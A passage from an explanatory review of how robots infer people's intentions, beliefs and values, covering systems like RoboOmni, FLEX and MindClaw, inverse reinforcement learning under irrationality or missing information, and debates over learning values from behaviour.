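People also convey what they want by talking to one another, often without addressing the robot. *RoboOmni* (Wang, Fu et al., 2025) gives the example of a family eating hot pot. The father says he bought fish balls for the children. The daughter says that one of her friends dislikes fish balls and loves egg dumplings, just as her mother does. Then the mother says, "Add a little of what I like." To work out that she means egg dumplings, a robot has to recognise who is speaking, which a transcript without speakers' names would not show, and connect her words with her daughter's earlier remark.

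RoboOmni is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs robot movements directly instead of passing a plan to separate control software. Its inputs are camera images and sound, including tone of voice and noises such as a doorbell. A single model encodes both, infers what the person wants, and generates a question to confirm it. In the hot pot example, the question was whether to add the egg dumpling. If the person says yes, the same model generates the arm's movements. It does not keep an explicit list of goals or separately estimate how probable each one is.

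Very few recordings pair family conversations with robot movements, so the researchers took existing recordings of robots carrying out commands and had GPT-4o rewrite each command as a household conversation that implied it. They then used speech software to turn the conversations into audio with more than 5,000 voices, sound effects and background noise. This produced about 141,000 training examples. People who checked a sample could identify the intended task in 98.7% of cases.

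In simulation, RoboOmni completed 85.6% of tasks, while the best existing VLA completed 25.9%. Most of that gap probably reflects differences in training. The existing VLAs were built to take a plain text command but received a transcript of a family conversation, whereas RoboOmni had trained on conversations produced in the same way as the test conversations. When ten volunteers recorded direct spoken instructions, RoboOmni scored 76.6% and the best VLA with speech recognition scored 73.8%.

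A separate test measured only whether a model recognised the intention. RoboOmni got 88.9% right, compared with 55.6% for GPT-4o working from an automatic transcript and 50.0% for a general-purpose model that also processes sound. These percentages correspond exactly to 16, 10 and 9 out of 18, so the test may have been very small. GPT-4o came second even though its transcript left out the tone of voice and any clue to who was speaking. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stronger reasoning, and today's models reason better than GPT-4o did.

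### Why a single camera frame can fit several intentions

If a camera image shows a hand around a mug on a shelf, the person may be taking the mug down or putting it away, and common sense can't determine which. A robot that saw the previous two seconds would know, because it would have seen whether the hand arrived empty or holding the mug.

VLAs have this problem with their own movements, because many of them choose each short burst of movement from the current image and instruction alone. *IntentVLA* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) illustrates it with a robot holding a slice of bread between a skillet and a plate. In some of the human demonstrations it learned from, the bread was moving to the skillet at this point, and in others it was moving back to the plate. Each demonstrator was consistent, but the robot chooses again every time it replans. If both continuations are equally likely and it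 replans four times, the probability that it makes the same choice every time is only 0.5³, or 0.125.

Lian and colleagues use "intent" to mean the stage of the task that the demonstrator had reached, not the goal of a person the robot is watching. The same ambiguity affects both the stage and the goal.

They built AliasBench, a benchmark of 12 simulated tasks, around such moments. To check that the images were ambiguous, they used a VLM to encode frames from these moments and found the five most similar frames for each. In 49.7% of cases, the similar frame came from a moment that required a different next step, so the current image was almost useless for choosing the next step. All the models in the table below trained on the same 100 demonstrations per task.

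| What the model used | Average success |
|---|---|
| The current frame | 9.0% |
| The current frame and the last 4 | 10.4% |
| The current frame and 4 spread over the last 16 | 28.1% |
| A memory that merges similar moments (MemoryVLA) | 14.9% |
| A short history, encoded separately (IntentVLA) | 45.8% |

Adding the last four frames hardly helped, probably because they were nearly identical to the current one. Spreading the same number of frames over a longer period almost tripled the success rate. Giving the main model eight or more full frames used up the computer's memory, so IntentVLA passes recent images through a second network that keeps only a compact summary of how the view has changed. Lian and colleagues suspect that MemoryVLA did poorly because it averages similar-looking moments, which these tasks require it to distinguish.

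A short history isn't enough for every task. IntentVLA succeeded in 75% of the tasks where it had to remember which side an object came from, but in only 17% of those where two arms passed an object between them. With two real robot arms, it put an average of 1.86 out of four snacks into a bag, compared with 1.20 for the model that used only the current frame. History can also reduce performance when the current image is sufficient. In a different simulator, IntentVLA put a spoon on a towel 71% of the time, compared with 83% for the single-frame model.

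Casper's results show the same benefit when the robot infers a person's intention. Liu and colleagues varied the length of the history from 4 to 140 time steps, and accuracy rose up to about 100 steps, then levelled off. After 40 steps in one task, the gripper was still between a basket and a bag, and Casper rightly made no suggestion. The drawback of waiting is that the user has to steer in the meantime.

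### Remembering what is out of view

Sometimes the missing information is too old to appear in a short history. A person might tell a robot, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" when the medicine is in a closed drawer across the room. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this request in September with a Unitree G1 humanoid and OpenAI's GPT Astra.

The robot first explores the kitchen, with Astra choosing where to look. It records video, laser scans and its own position, and Astra turns these into a simulated copy of the room. When a request arrives, the model searches its stored images, finds the drawer and calls a series of ready-made skills for walking, opening drawers, picking things up and putting them down. Each skill reports whether it worked, so the model can change its next step. In the demonstration, the robot fetched the medicine, handed it over and then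 threw away a spoiled carton, which the person had also requested. It needed no training in that kitchen.

HomeBody is a striking example of how far direct interpretation has come, but the evidence consists of two demonstrations, this one and a tidying task. They show that the system can work but are too few to show how often it does. The medicine request also leaves out only the object's location. If the drawer held two people's tablets, the robot would have to infer which ones "my medicine" meant, and a map of the kitchen wouldn't help. A builder would need to add information about who was speaking and who owned which tablets, and a rule that the robot must check before handing over anything dangerous.

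### Generalising from one object to a category

A correction can also be incomplete. Someone who calls out "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" probably cares about the phone beside it too. A robot can't act on either concern if neither object is on its list of features.

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces a system called FLEX that edits the list. It comes from researchers at MIT and New York University led by Andreea Bobu, who also co-wrote the study in which a robot named the feature that its demonstrations had neglected. FLEX uses a language model, GPT-4o, in three steps:

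1. *Add.* If nothing on the list accounts for the correction, the model proposes a new feature, here the distance to the laptop, and writes the code to measure it.
2. *Generalise.* The model infers a broader purpose, such as protecting electronics, and rewrites the feature to cover every object that fits. The phone is now included.
3. *Mask.* The model goes through the list and removes whatever no longer matters, such as the distance to a wooden bowl.

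FLEX uses a language model to guess which features matter, then maximum-entropy IRL to estimate their weights from demonstrations. In Infobae's *El MIT desarrolló un sistema que permite a los robots entender* (2026), Nathan Dennler, one of the researchers, says that a language model is suited to guessing what matters because people have written countless times about phones that fell into water and computers that stopped working after a coffee spill.

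In a gridworld task that required all three steps, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale from 0 for the worst behaviour to 1 for the best. An earlier method that only adds features scored 0.69, and one that starts with a long list and only removes features scored 0.83. A method that used the same language model as FLEX, but asked it to rewrite the whole list in one go, scored 0.78 on this task and between 0.64 and 0.99 across the seven types of task. So dividing the problem into defined steps makes the result more reliable, even with the same language model.

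Twelve people typed corrections to a simulated arm that was carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both earlier methods at understanding their intentions. But the researchers had assigned them their preferences, all of which most people share, such as keeping a flame away from paper. The researchers acknowledge that FLEX breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

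Generalising can also hide a preference from the rest of the system. Suppose a person goes around the laptop 9 times in 10, as before, but doesn't mind carrying coffee over an old phone. With β at 1 and a 2-metre detour in both cases, the person goes around the phone only 12% of the time. If the laptop and the phone each had their own feature, IRL would learn penalties of about 4.2 and 0. If they share the feature "electronics" and appear equally often, the demonstrations include a detour on 51% of trips, and IRL learns a single penalty of 2.04. That almost exactly offsets the longer route, so the robot is nearly indifferent to passing over the laptop. More demonstrations of the same kind won't fix this, because the two objects share one weight. A builder could guard against it by checking whether splitting the category makes the model fit the demonstrations much better.

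FLEX also ignores part of what people say. If told to stay *even further* from the laptop, it treats the laptop as relevant but doesn't raise the penalty. Masked IRL, a related MIT method, fills in overly vague requests instead of broadening specific ones. According to MIT AeroAstro, it can elaborate on an instruction as general as "stay away", but it doesn't yet use cameras to see what is nearby.

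### Confidence, spatial reasoning and delay

These models have the advantage of broad common sense. Nobody had to program Casper with facts about pasta or FLEX with facts about spilled coffee, and writing such knowledge by hand for a whole house would be impractical. But a robot also needs to detect when a particular person wants something unusual, which requires a good estimate of its own uncertainty.

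A system's estimates are *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the guesses it makes with 80% confidence are right. Casper's vote is a rough substitute. Suppose there are two options, five parallel calls, and a rule that four must agree. If each call were right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the system would make a suggestion 42% of the time and be right in 79% of those cases. But the calls are not independent, because they use the same model and images. If the gripper blocks the camera's view of the correct container, all five may agree on the wrong one. Liu and colleagues found that the vote reduced the share of wrong suggestions for every length of history they tested, but they list better measures of uncertainty as future work.

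CLIPS has a firmer basis for its probabilities, although they depend on the language model's scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose older base models, which have not been further trained as assistants, because these spread their probabilities more widely. A model that gave nearly all the probability to one phrasing would make CLIPS overconfident whenever a person used a different one. Like any Bayesian method, CLIPS can also be confidently wrong if the true goal isn't among the goals it considers.

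Spatial reasoning used to be the clearest weakness of direct guessing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues gave GPT-4V, a VLM from 2023, the rules of the gridworld, the instruction and the final picture of each problem. It assigned the true goal a probability of 0.29, where chance was 0.25, and its answers about goals correlated with people's at only 0.10. CLIPS, by contrast, received an exact description of the map, an advantage GenEA also had over the VLM in its own comparison. Three years later, Astra can choose viewpoints in an unfamiliar kitchen and reconstruct the room from what the robot records. Repeating the gridworld test with a current model would still be useful, since finding a drawer is a different skill from working out which of three red keys somebody needs.

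Builders have found ways to reduce the spatial reasoning a model has to do. Casper's arrows, masks and labels raised its accuracy by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Its prompt also includes a 0.7-metre limit on the arms' reach and a tip to treat visible floor between the robot and an object as a sign that the object is too far away.

Delay depends mostly on how many models must run in sequence. RoboOmni takes about half as long per step as systems that first convert speech to text, because it skips that stage. Casper hides much of its delay by working while the user steers, but some participants still found it slow. FLEX takes about five seconds to process a correction, according to OKDIARIO's *Le pidieron a un brazo robótico virtual que no derramara el café*. That is fast enough to improve the arm's next attempt, but too slow to stop a spill that has already begun, when the person would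 do better to push the arm away before explaining the correction.

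## Allowing for people's mistakes, limits and private knowledge

The noisily rational model allows only for random mistakes, but many mistakes have a cause. Suppose a man wants the scissors, which he keeps in the left kitchen drawer. While he was out, somebody moved them to the right drawer and put the tape in their place. He opens the left drawer, searches it and closes it without taking anything.

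A robot saw the swap and considers it equally likely that the man wants the scissors or the tape. As in the example of the tea and the fridge, each wrong move adds two steps, so with β at 1 he makes the better move with a probability of 0.88. If the robot assumes that he knows where everything is, the probability that he wants the tape rises to 0.88 when he opens the left drawer, which now holds the tape, and the robot may offer it to him. When he closes the drawer without taking the tape, the probability drops back to 0.5. The robot is no closer to knowing that he wants the scissors, because on its assumptions he has made exactly one mistake whichever item he wants.

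### Inferring beliefs and goals together

The robot can correct for this by treating his belief as a second unknown. If it allows a 20% chance that he doesn't know about the swap, it has four combinations of goal and belief to compare. Once he has looked inside the drawer, he knows what it contains, so his second move depends only on what he wants.

| What he wants and knows | At the start | After he opens the left drawer | After he closes it empty-handed |
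|---|---|---|---|
| Tape, knows about the swap | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Scissors, knows about the swap | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Tape, doesn't know | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Scissors, doesn't know | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.48 |

The robot now gives the scissors a probability of nearly three-quarters. It also estimates about a 50% chance that he missed the swap, so telling him where the scissors are would probably help.

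The 2009 version of inverse planning assumed that the person knew the whole layout. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (2017). In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. There are only two parking spaces, and he can see only the nearer one, where the Korean truck is. He walks past it and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far space, turns back and goes to the Korean truck. People who watch this infer that he wanted Mexican food most and expected to find that truck round the corner, even though there is no Mexican truck in the scene.

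The model handles one action as follows:

1. It lists combinations of what the person might want, what they might believe at first, and how the world might be.
2. For each possible world, it works out what is in the person's line of sight.
3. It updates the person's beliefs to fit what they have seen.
4. It plans with those beliefs, and the noisily rational model gives the probability of the action.

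Bayes' rule then combines the pieces:

P(beliefs, wants, sights, world | action) ∝ P(action | new beliefs, wants) × P(new beliefs | sights, first beliefs) × P(sights | world) × P(first beliefs, wants, world)

Across 73 scenarios, sixteen people rated what the student wanted and what he had believed. The table gives the correlations between their ratings and the predictions of four models.

| Model | Wants | Beliefs |
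|---|---|---|
| Infers wants and beliefs together | .91 | .78 |
| Assumes he knows where the trucks are | .72 | −.02 |
| Assumes walking costs him nothing | .75 | .10 |
| Uses only the direction of movement | .62 | .77 |

The model that assumed people had complete knowledge made worse inferences about their wants, even though it had nothing else to infer. The movement rule matched the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but only after the researchers fitted five weights to those ratings. As in the 2009 experiments, the correlations measure agreement with people's judgments, not accuracy. The researchers excluded five scenarios that no rational plan could explain, so the full model covers people who act sensibly on a false belief, and other kinds of error need other methods.

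In a second experiment, participants couldn't see the trucks and had to infer their locations from how somebody searched for lunch. The model's answers correlated with the participants' at .91. A robot could use the same inference to learn about places its cameras can't see. If someone who wants sugar looks into a cupboard and then searches elsewhere, the sugar probably isn't in that cupboard.

The difficulty is the number of possible worlds. The second experiment had 24, but ten objects that could each be in any of ten drawers have ten billion possible arrangements, and a person could be wrong about where any of the objects is.

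### Correcting a false belief only when it blocks the task

A robot that pointed out every false belief it detected would be annoying. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of whether a robot can wait until its help is needed. In one simulated scene, David doesn't know that his apple is now in the fridge. The robot should do nothing while he is busy with something else, and fetch the apple once he has looked for it and not found it.

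The researchers' system, MindClaw, keeps a table of where each object is and where each person believes it is. After each observation, a controller chooses whether to update the table, reason about the person, act or do nothing. The researchers compared MindClaw with models that chose what to do directly from observations of the scene.

| System | Stepped in at the right time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
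|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | about 36% | 99.9% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A system can score highly for silence by never intervening. OneThinker did this, so it scored perfectly on the second measure and would get 50% on an average of the first two. The other columns are more informative, and even MindClaw failed most of the time on those. MindClaw completed no tasks without its table of beliefs. All the homes were simulated, and models newer than GPT-5.4 might do better.

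The rule behind the test also needs an exception. If a man leaves the house believing that the hob is off when it is on, the robot should tell him, even though his false belief doesn't block anything he is trying to do.

### When the person knows more than the robot

Sometimes the person knows something the robot doesn't. For example, if someone smells that the milk has gone off and pours a full carton down the sink, a robot with only a camera might wrongly infer that the person dislikes milk.

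Rawat and Rust explain that economists build their models on the assumption that the researcher observes only part of what the person observes, so a choice that follows entirely from what the person sees can look random to the researcher. On this view, a low β may mean that the robot lacks information the person has, rather than that the person is careless.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of the harm this mistake can do. Doctors always choose treatment A for patients with low blood pressure, who make up 25% of cases, and treatment B for everyone else. If the records omit blood pressure, standard IRL infers a reward under which B is better and a quarter of the decisions were poor. A machine that acted on this reward would give B to the patients who need A.

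Their method assumes instead that the experts chose well, and estimates how much information must be missing:

1. It runs ordinary IRL on the recorded data and freezes the resulting reward function.
2. For each episode, such as one patient's stay, it finds the smallest adjustments to the reward that make the actions look nearly optimal.
3. It adds up the size of the adjustments.

In simulated navigation, the adjustments had a size of 1.2 when one hidden fact determined whether the agent turned left or right, 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined them. In real intensive-care records, the size was 5.6 with all the recorded features and 13.7 when the researchers hid everything except the time. Adding back features that predicted little left it almost unchanged at 13.6. The method also matched more of the clinicians' actions than ordinary inverse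 reinforcement learning (89% against 63% with all features), but this is weaker evidence because each episode gets its own adjustments to explain its own actions.

A builder can use the result to see how much is missing and roughly where, but not what it is. In a home, large adjustments clustered around the fridge would be a reason to add a sensor or ask a question. These adjustments would be misleading if the person was careless there, because the method treats every odd choice as an informed one.

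### People who are still learning what they like

People also make choices to find out what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several film genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. A robot that treats the early choices as settled preferences will underestimate how much that person likes thrillers.

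Suppose the owner of a new coffee machine spends 20 mornings trying each of its four drinks five times. After that, they choose espresso on 85% of mornings and each of the other drinks on 5%. With β at 1, their preference for espresso over any other drink is ln(85/5), or 2.8. Twenty mornings after the trial period, the robot has counted 22 espressos and 6 of each other drink, including the trials, so it estimates the preference at ln(22/6), or only 1.3. The estimate is 2.5 by 200 mornings after the trial period.

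Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this kind of averaging eventually works if the person follows the noisily rational model and gets better at judging what they like. If the person learns at a typical rate, the robot's average error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of choices.

They also tried a weaker assumption, that the person's choices end up nearly as good, on average, as always choosing the best option. The robot can then learn the favourite by assuming that the latest choice is the best one, but it can't learn how the other options compare. Someone who has espresso every morning might dislike the other three drinks or like all four equally, so if the espresso runs out, the robot has no basis for suggesting a substitute. These results are theoretical and assume that the robot sees every choice. A builder could get around the problem more quickly by having the robot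 give less weight to what people do in their first weeks with anything new.

### People who plan only a few steps ahead

In the kitchen with the wall, the woman could reach the fridge only by going left and around. If she plans only a step or two ahead, she may instead walk right, straight towards the fridge and into the dead end. A robot that assumes she plans the whole route learns nothing from this, because going right is an equally bad move whether she wants tea or the fridge. If the recycling bin is in the dead end, the robot may conclude that she wants the bin. But if the robot knows that she plans only a step or two ahead, her step to the right is good evidence that she wants the fridge.

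*Human irrationality* (2021) measured this effect in small random worlds and a driving simulation. Assuming noisy rationality made inference much worse when the person was irrational in some other, systematic way. In many cases, though, modeling the right type of irrationality with the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality.

People's foresight also varies from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, trained several planners that share one reward function but add it up over different numbers of steps, such as 2, 3, 5 and 10. A separate network sets each planner's weight in each situation. They tested this method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 drivers overtaking cars on a simulated highway. In new episodes, it predicted 65% of the pedestrians'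 actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for an established IRL method that assumes unlimited foresight.

This is good evidence about how people plan, but it does little to show that standard IRL had inferred their goals wrongly. The rewards from the two methods correlated at about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, which is close to the correlation between two training runs of the same method. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better model of how people pursue the reward. Behaviour cloning predicted the actions even better (69% and 79%).

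### When a person's body limits the choice

A robot can also mistake a physical limit for a preference. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair keeps plain mugs on a low shelf and patterned ones on a high shelf, and takes a plain mug nine times in ten. With β at 1, a robot that assumes both shelves are equally easy to reach infers that she prefers plain mugs by ln 9, or 2.2. If the high shelf actually takes her 5 more units of effort on the same scale, she prefers the patterned mugs by 5 − 2.2 = 2.8. Without any preference, she would take a patterned mug less than once in a hundred times.

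The fix is to plan using the person's own effort and possible actions, as GenEA does when it simulates whether a task needs one hand or two. But the robot can't estimate her effort from these same choices, because they reveal only the difference between effort and preference. It needs separate evidence, such as which shelf she uses when the mugs on both are identical. If she can't reach the high shelf at all, her choices don't show whether she likes patterned mugs.

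Zhang and colleagues include wheelchair users and children in their scenarios, where the robot has to complete a step the person can't perform. Few studies seem to test reward inference across people with different physical abilities, which is a serious gap for robots that companies want to sell as carers.

### Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from errors

All of these fixes assume something about how people turn wants into actions. They assume that the man searches sensibly given his beliefs, that the doctors know what they are doing, and that the coffee drinker eventually settles down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a robot can't learn how people turn wants into actions from behaviour alone, so it still has to rely on a builder's guess.

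They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The robot sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R always take the same action, because the action that scores highest under R scores lowest under −R. So a man who goes straight to the scissors may want them and be perfectly good at getting what he wants, or he may want to avoid them and be perfectly bad at avoiding them. Both explanations predict the same movements in every kitchen.

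The noisily rational model also allows two opposite explanations of the same behavior. The person may tend to choose low-cost actions, or may tend to choose high-cost actions when every cost has the opposite sign. Both explanations give the same predictions because reversing the sign of β and of every cost leaves exp(−β × cost) unchanged. Builders exclude the second by requiring β to be at least zero, but no observation of the person could justify that requirement.

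More varied demonstrations don't help. They could distinguish the laptop from the lamp because we assumed a model of the human in that calculation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation, and the problem remains. The robot can't find a safe compromise either, because whatever it does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

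Scientists usually deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. By that measure, some absurd accounts of the man at the drawers do very well:

| Account | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| He wants nothing and follows a fixed routine | Ignores the reward | Zero for everything |
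| He wants to do exactly what he does | Takes the action that scores highest now | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else |
| He wants to do anything except what he does | Takes the action that scores lowest now | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else |

On the second account, he wanted to search the wrong drawer, so searching it was not a mistake. Each account needs only a program that reproduces his behaviour, plus a few lines. Any other account that fits must also reproduce his behaviour, so it can't be much shorter. Reversing both signs in the sensible account, whatever it is, gives another account that fits his behaviour and is almost exactly as short.

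The proof holds for any programming language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, informally, that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They label this a conjecture. The main argument doesn't depend on it, since a rule that can't distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite can't identify what the person wants.

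*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the two, compares this with physics. If two theories of gravity always make identical predictions, an engineer can use either. Two accounts of a person can also make identical predictions, but a robot trying to help has to choose between them, because it will hand the man his scissors under one and hide them under the other.

### What assumptions, other evidence and error bounds can do

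The argument rules out inference without assumptions, but it doesn't settle how many assumptions a robot needs. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree. People must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. A robot could start with a few of these, such as that people don't want to burn themselves and that they pursue all their wants in roughly the same way. If it then saw a man snatch his hand from a hot pan, it could conclude that he isn't a minimiser there, and so isn't one at the drawers either.

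With partial assumptions like these, a robot can infer which option a person prefers, but its estimate of how strongly they prefer it still depends on how careful it thinks they are. The assumptions also fail for anyone who pursues some wants much less competently than others, such as a person with an addiction.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob is playing as if he has them. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and think Bob is unlikely to have those cards, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two reward functions are opposites, but the bet fits both. If we could see that her decision used the cards and ignored Bob's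 behaviour, we would know that she wanted the money.

A household robot can't inspect anyone's reasoning, but it can see whether the man read the label on a drawer before opening it, or hear him mutter "where are the scissors?" Such cues are often the quickest way to tell ignorance from indifference. The proof still applies, because speech and gaze are also behaviour, and a man who wanted to avoid the scissors but always did the opposite of what he wanted would mutter the same words. The robot therefore has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. Even looking inside someone's head would help only if we knew what we were seeing represented.

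In a third line of work, researchers accept that the human model will be wrong and study how much harm this does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identify conditions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. Under those conditions, improving the human model reliably helps reward inference. However, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, analyse how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a given limit, and conclude that even mild departures can cause large errors.

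The laptop formula shows how both can be right. If the true frequency of the short route is 12% and the robot's model of the person predicts 10%, the inferred penalty is off by 0.2. If the two frequencies are one in a thousand and one in a million, they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the penalty is off by 6.9. Small errors in the predicted frequency of very rare actions can therefore badly distort the inferred reward, and these are often the actions a robot most needs to avoid.

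An error in the reward matters only if it changes what the robot does. If a person goes around the laptop nine times in ten, the robot infers a penalty above 2 for any positive β, so it takes the 2-metre detour even if its β is wrong. If it then faced a 5-metre detour, it would carry the coffee over the laptop if it had assumed a β of 1, but around it if it had assumed 0.5.

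## From inferred intentions to human values

A hypothetical household robot correctly infers, on each of 100 nights, what a woman called Maya means to do after dinner. On 95 nights she means to leave the dishes in the sink and go to bed, and on the other five she means to wash them. With β set to 1, the noisily rational model converts this record into a preference of ln(95/5), or about 2.9, for leaving the dishes.

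At least five explanations fit the same record:

- Maya would rather have a free evening than a clean sink.
- She got into the habit when her daughter was a baby and has never reconsidered it.
- She comes home from work too tired to wash up.
- She cooks, and her partner Tom washes up in the morning.
- The dishwasher is broken, and she hates washing by hand.

If each explanation predicts dishes in the sink on 95% of nights, the record can't favour any of them, however long it gets.

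Inferring Maya's values from her intentions takes two more steps. To infer a preference, the robot has to know that she would keep making this choice if her circumstances changed, which is likely under the first explanation and doubtful under the other four. To infer a value, it also has to know that she thinks the choice is worth making, because she might always prefer free evenings and still wish she were tidier.

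### The case for relying on behaviour

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the best-known case for learning human values from behaviour. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles: a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it should start out uncertain about what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

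The robot could just ask Maya, and Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, counts asking as a way of observing behaviour. His list of evidence includes choices, inaction, requests, permissions, artifacts and social structures. Maya's complaint at breakfast about the sink is therefore evidence, and so are the repair appointment on her calendar and the chore rota on the fridge. The recipe from Jeon and colleagues can combine all of these, so the 100 nights at the sink are one factor among many.

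Maya may know her values by introspection, but a robot seems able to learn them only from what she says or does. She also can't list everything she cares about in advance, which is why Russell wants the machine to stay uncertain. A robot that keeps considering all five explanations can recover from a bad first guess.

This seems right, and nobody building a household robot should ignore what people do. But the argument is persuasive partly because "behaviour" covers so much, and it doesn't settle how much a robot can learn from the sink alone. Russell uses "preference" just as broadly, to mean a ranking of gambles over complete futures, which would include Maya's wish to be a considerate partner as well as her liking for free evenings. In earlier conference slides, Russell (2017) worded the same principles in terms of human "values". The change of word matters little if preferences rank entire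 futures, but it matters a lot for a robot that has fitted one number to evidence from a sink.

Russell also accepts that people's actions often fail to reflect their preferences. He adds that people organise their behaviour in levels, with small choices serving larger commitments. Maya may go to bed early because she gets up at five for a job that pays for her evening classes. A robot that doesn't know about the classes will draw the wrong conclusion from the dishes.

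### Revealed preference and its critics

*Revealed preference* is the idea in economics that people's choices show what they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces the use of preferences as a stand-in for values in AI to this theory. One example of this use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs.

The main criticism is that choices reflect everything that influences behaviour, and it is hard to tell from a choice which influence produced it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who puts career before relationships, which looks the same whether the reason is ambition or social pressure. Choices driven by impulses, fads and addictions are similarly hard to tell apart from those that reflect a person's values.

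Economists know this and have proposed fixes. Some leave out choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction, and others try to work out what a person would choose with full information and no biases. Edelman and colleagues reply that each fix needs a judgment from outside the theory about which conditions distort a choice. That judgment is hard to make about Maya's tiredness. If the robot discards every choice she made while tired, it may have almost no evenings left to learn from, but if it keeps them, it will mistake her exhaustion for a preference for dirty dishes. More nights of data won't settle whether her long hours distort her life or belong to the life she has chosen, because that is partly a question about how she ought to live.

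Habits are a little easier to handle. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) recommend modelling people as *resource-rational*, meaning that they make sensible use of limited time and thought. On this view, a habit saves the effort of deciding again, and a decision made after long thought is better evidence than a quick one. The afternoon Maya spent comparing dishwashers would then count for more than any single night of washing dishes. They suggest that assuming people are resource-rational may also help with the problem Armstrong and Mindermann proved, that behaviour alone can't separate wants from errors, but it is still an assumption. A habit is also mostly evidence about the period when it formed, so if Maya's daughter is now ten, Maya's habit of washing dishes may show what she needed a decade ago.

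People also value conditions they did nothing to bring about. Shah and colleagues, who developed RLSP, give the example of breathable air. The atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of what people do, so their algorithm would never infer that people want it. They think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable systems. Homes have small versions of the problem, such as the daylight from the window above Maya's sink. Nothing in the record of the dishes would stop a robot from blocking that light with a stacked drying rack.

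Russell's broader notion of behaviour fills part of this gap, because people pass clean-air laws and Maya would move the rack. But such evidence tends to appear only once the condition is under threat. His other safeguard is that a robot should avoid changing things whose value it doesn't know. For that to work, the robot has to treat missing evidence as a reason for uncertainty, not as a sign that people don't care. The robot using RLSP didn't do this for the distant vase and broke it.

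### Should an assistant answer to preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from such problems. They argue that an AI system should meet standards suited to its role, and that a person's preferences are only part of what it needs to know to do so.

Their argument starts from the claim that people construct preferences out of reasons and values. Philosophers call "preference" a thin concept because it conveys only that one option ranks above another. Thick concepts, such as health or helpfulness, both describe and evaluate. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several thick concepts, weighs the results against each other where possible, and then acts. Maya might judge that leaving the dishes is good for her rest, bad for the kitchen and unfair to Tom, but the robot sees only that she goes to bed.

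The missing reasons matter as soon as a new option appears, and the robot is a new option. Maya's record shows that she chooses sleep over washing up, but not what she would want if a machine could wash up while she slept. She would probably be delighted if she wants a tidy kitchen but wants rest more, but not if she leaves the dishes because Tom likes a quiet half-hour at the sink before work.

They also argue that some options can't be ranked. Maya may find an hour with her daughter and a kitchen that Tom can use in the morning so different that neither is better. The two aren't equal either, because adding five minutes to the hour wouldn't make it the better option. A reward function gives each option a number, so either one scores higher or they tie. If Maya chose each about half the time, IRL would score them as tied, and the robot would then treat five extra minutes as enough to make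 the hour better.

In their view, reward learning is still appropriate for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they are usually willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort, and a single score can represent the result. Loading a dishwasher is probably a similar task. But an assistant that helps someone across many settings for years can't use a single set of preferences as its target, because the person's preferences will change and will conflict from one setting to another.

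For such an assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, with four features:

- It doesn't presume to know what the person wants, or that a preference from one setting carries over to another.
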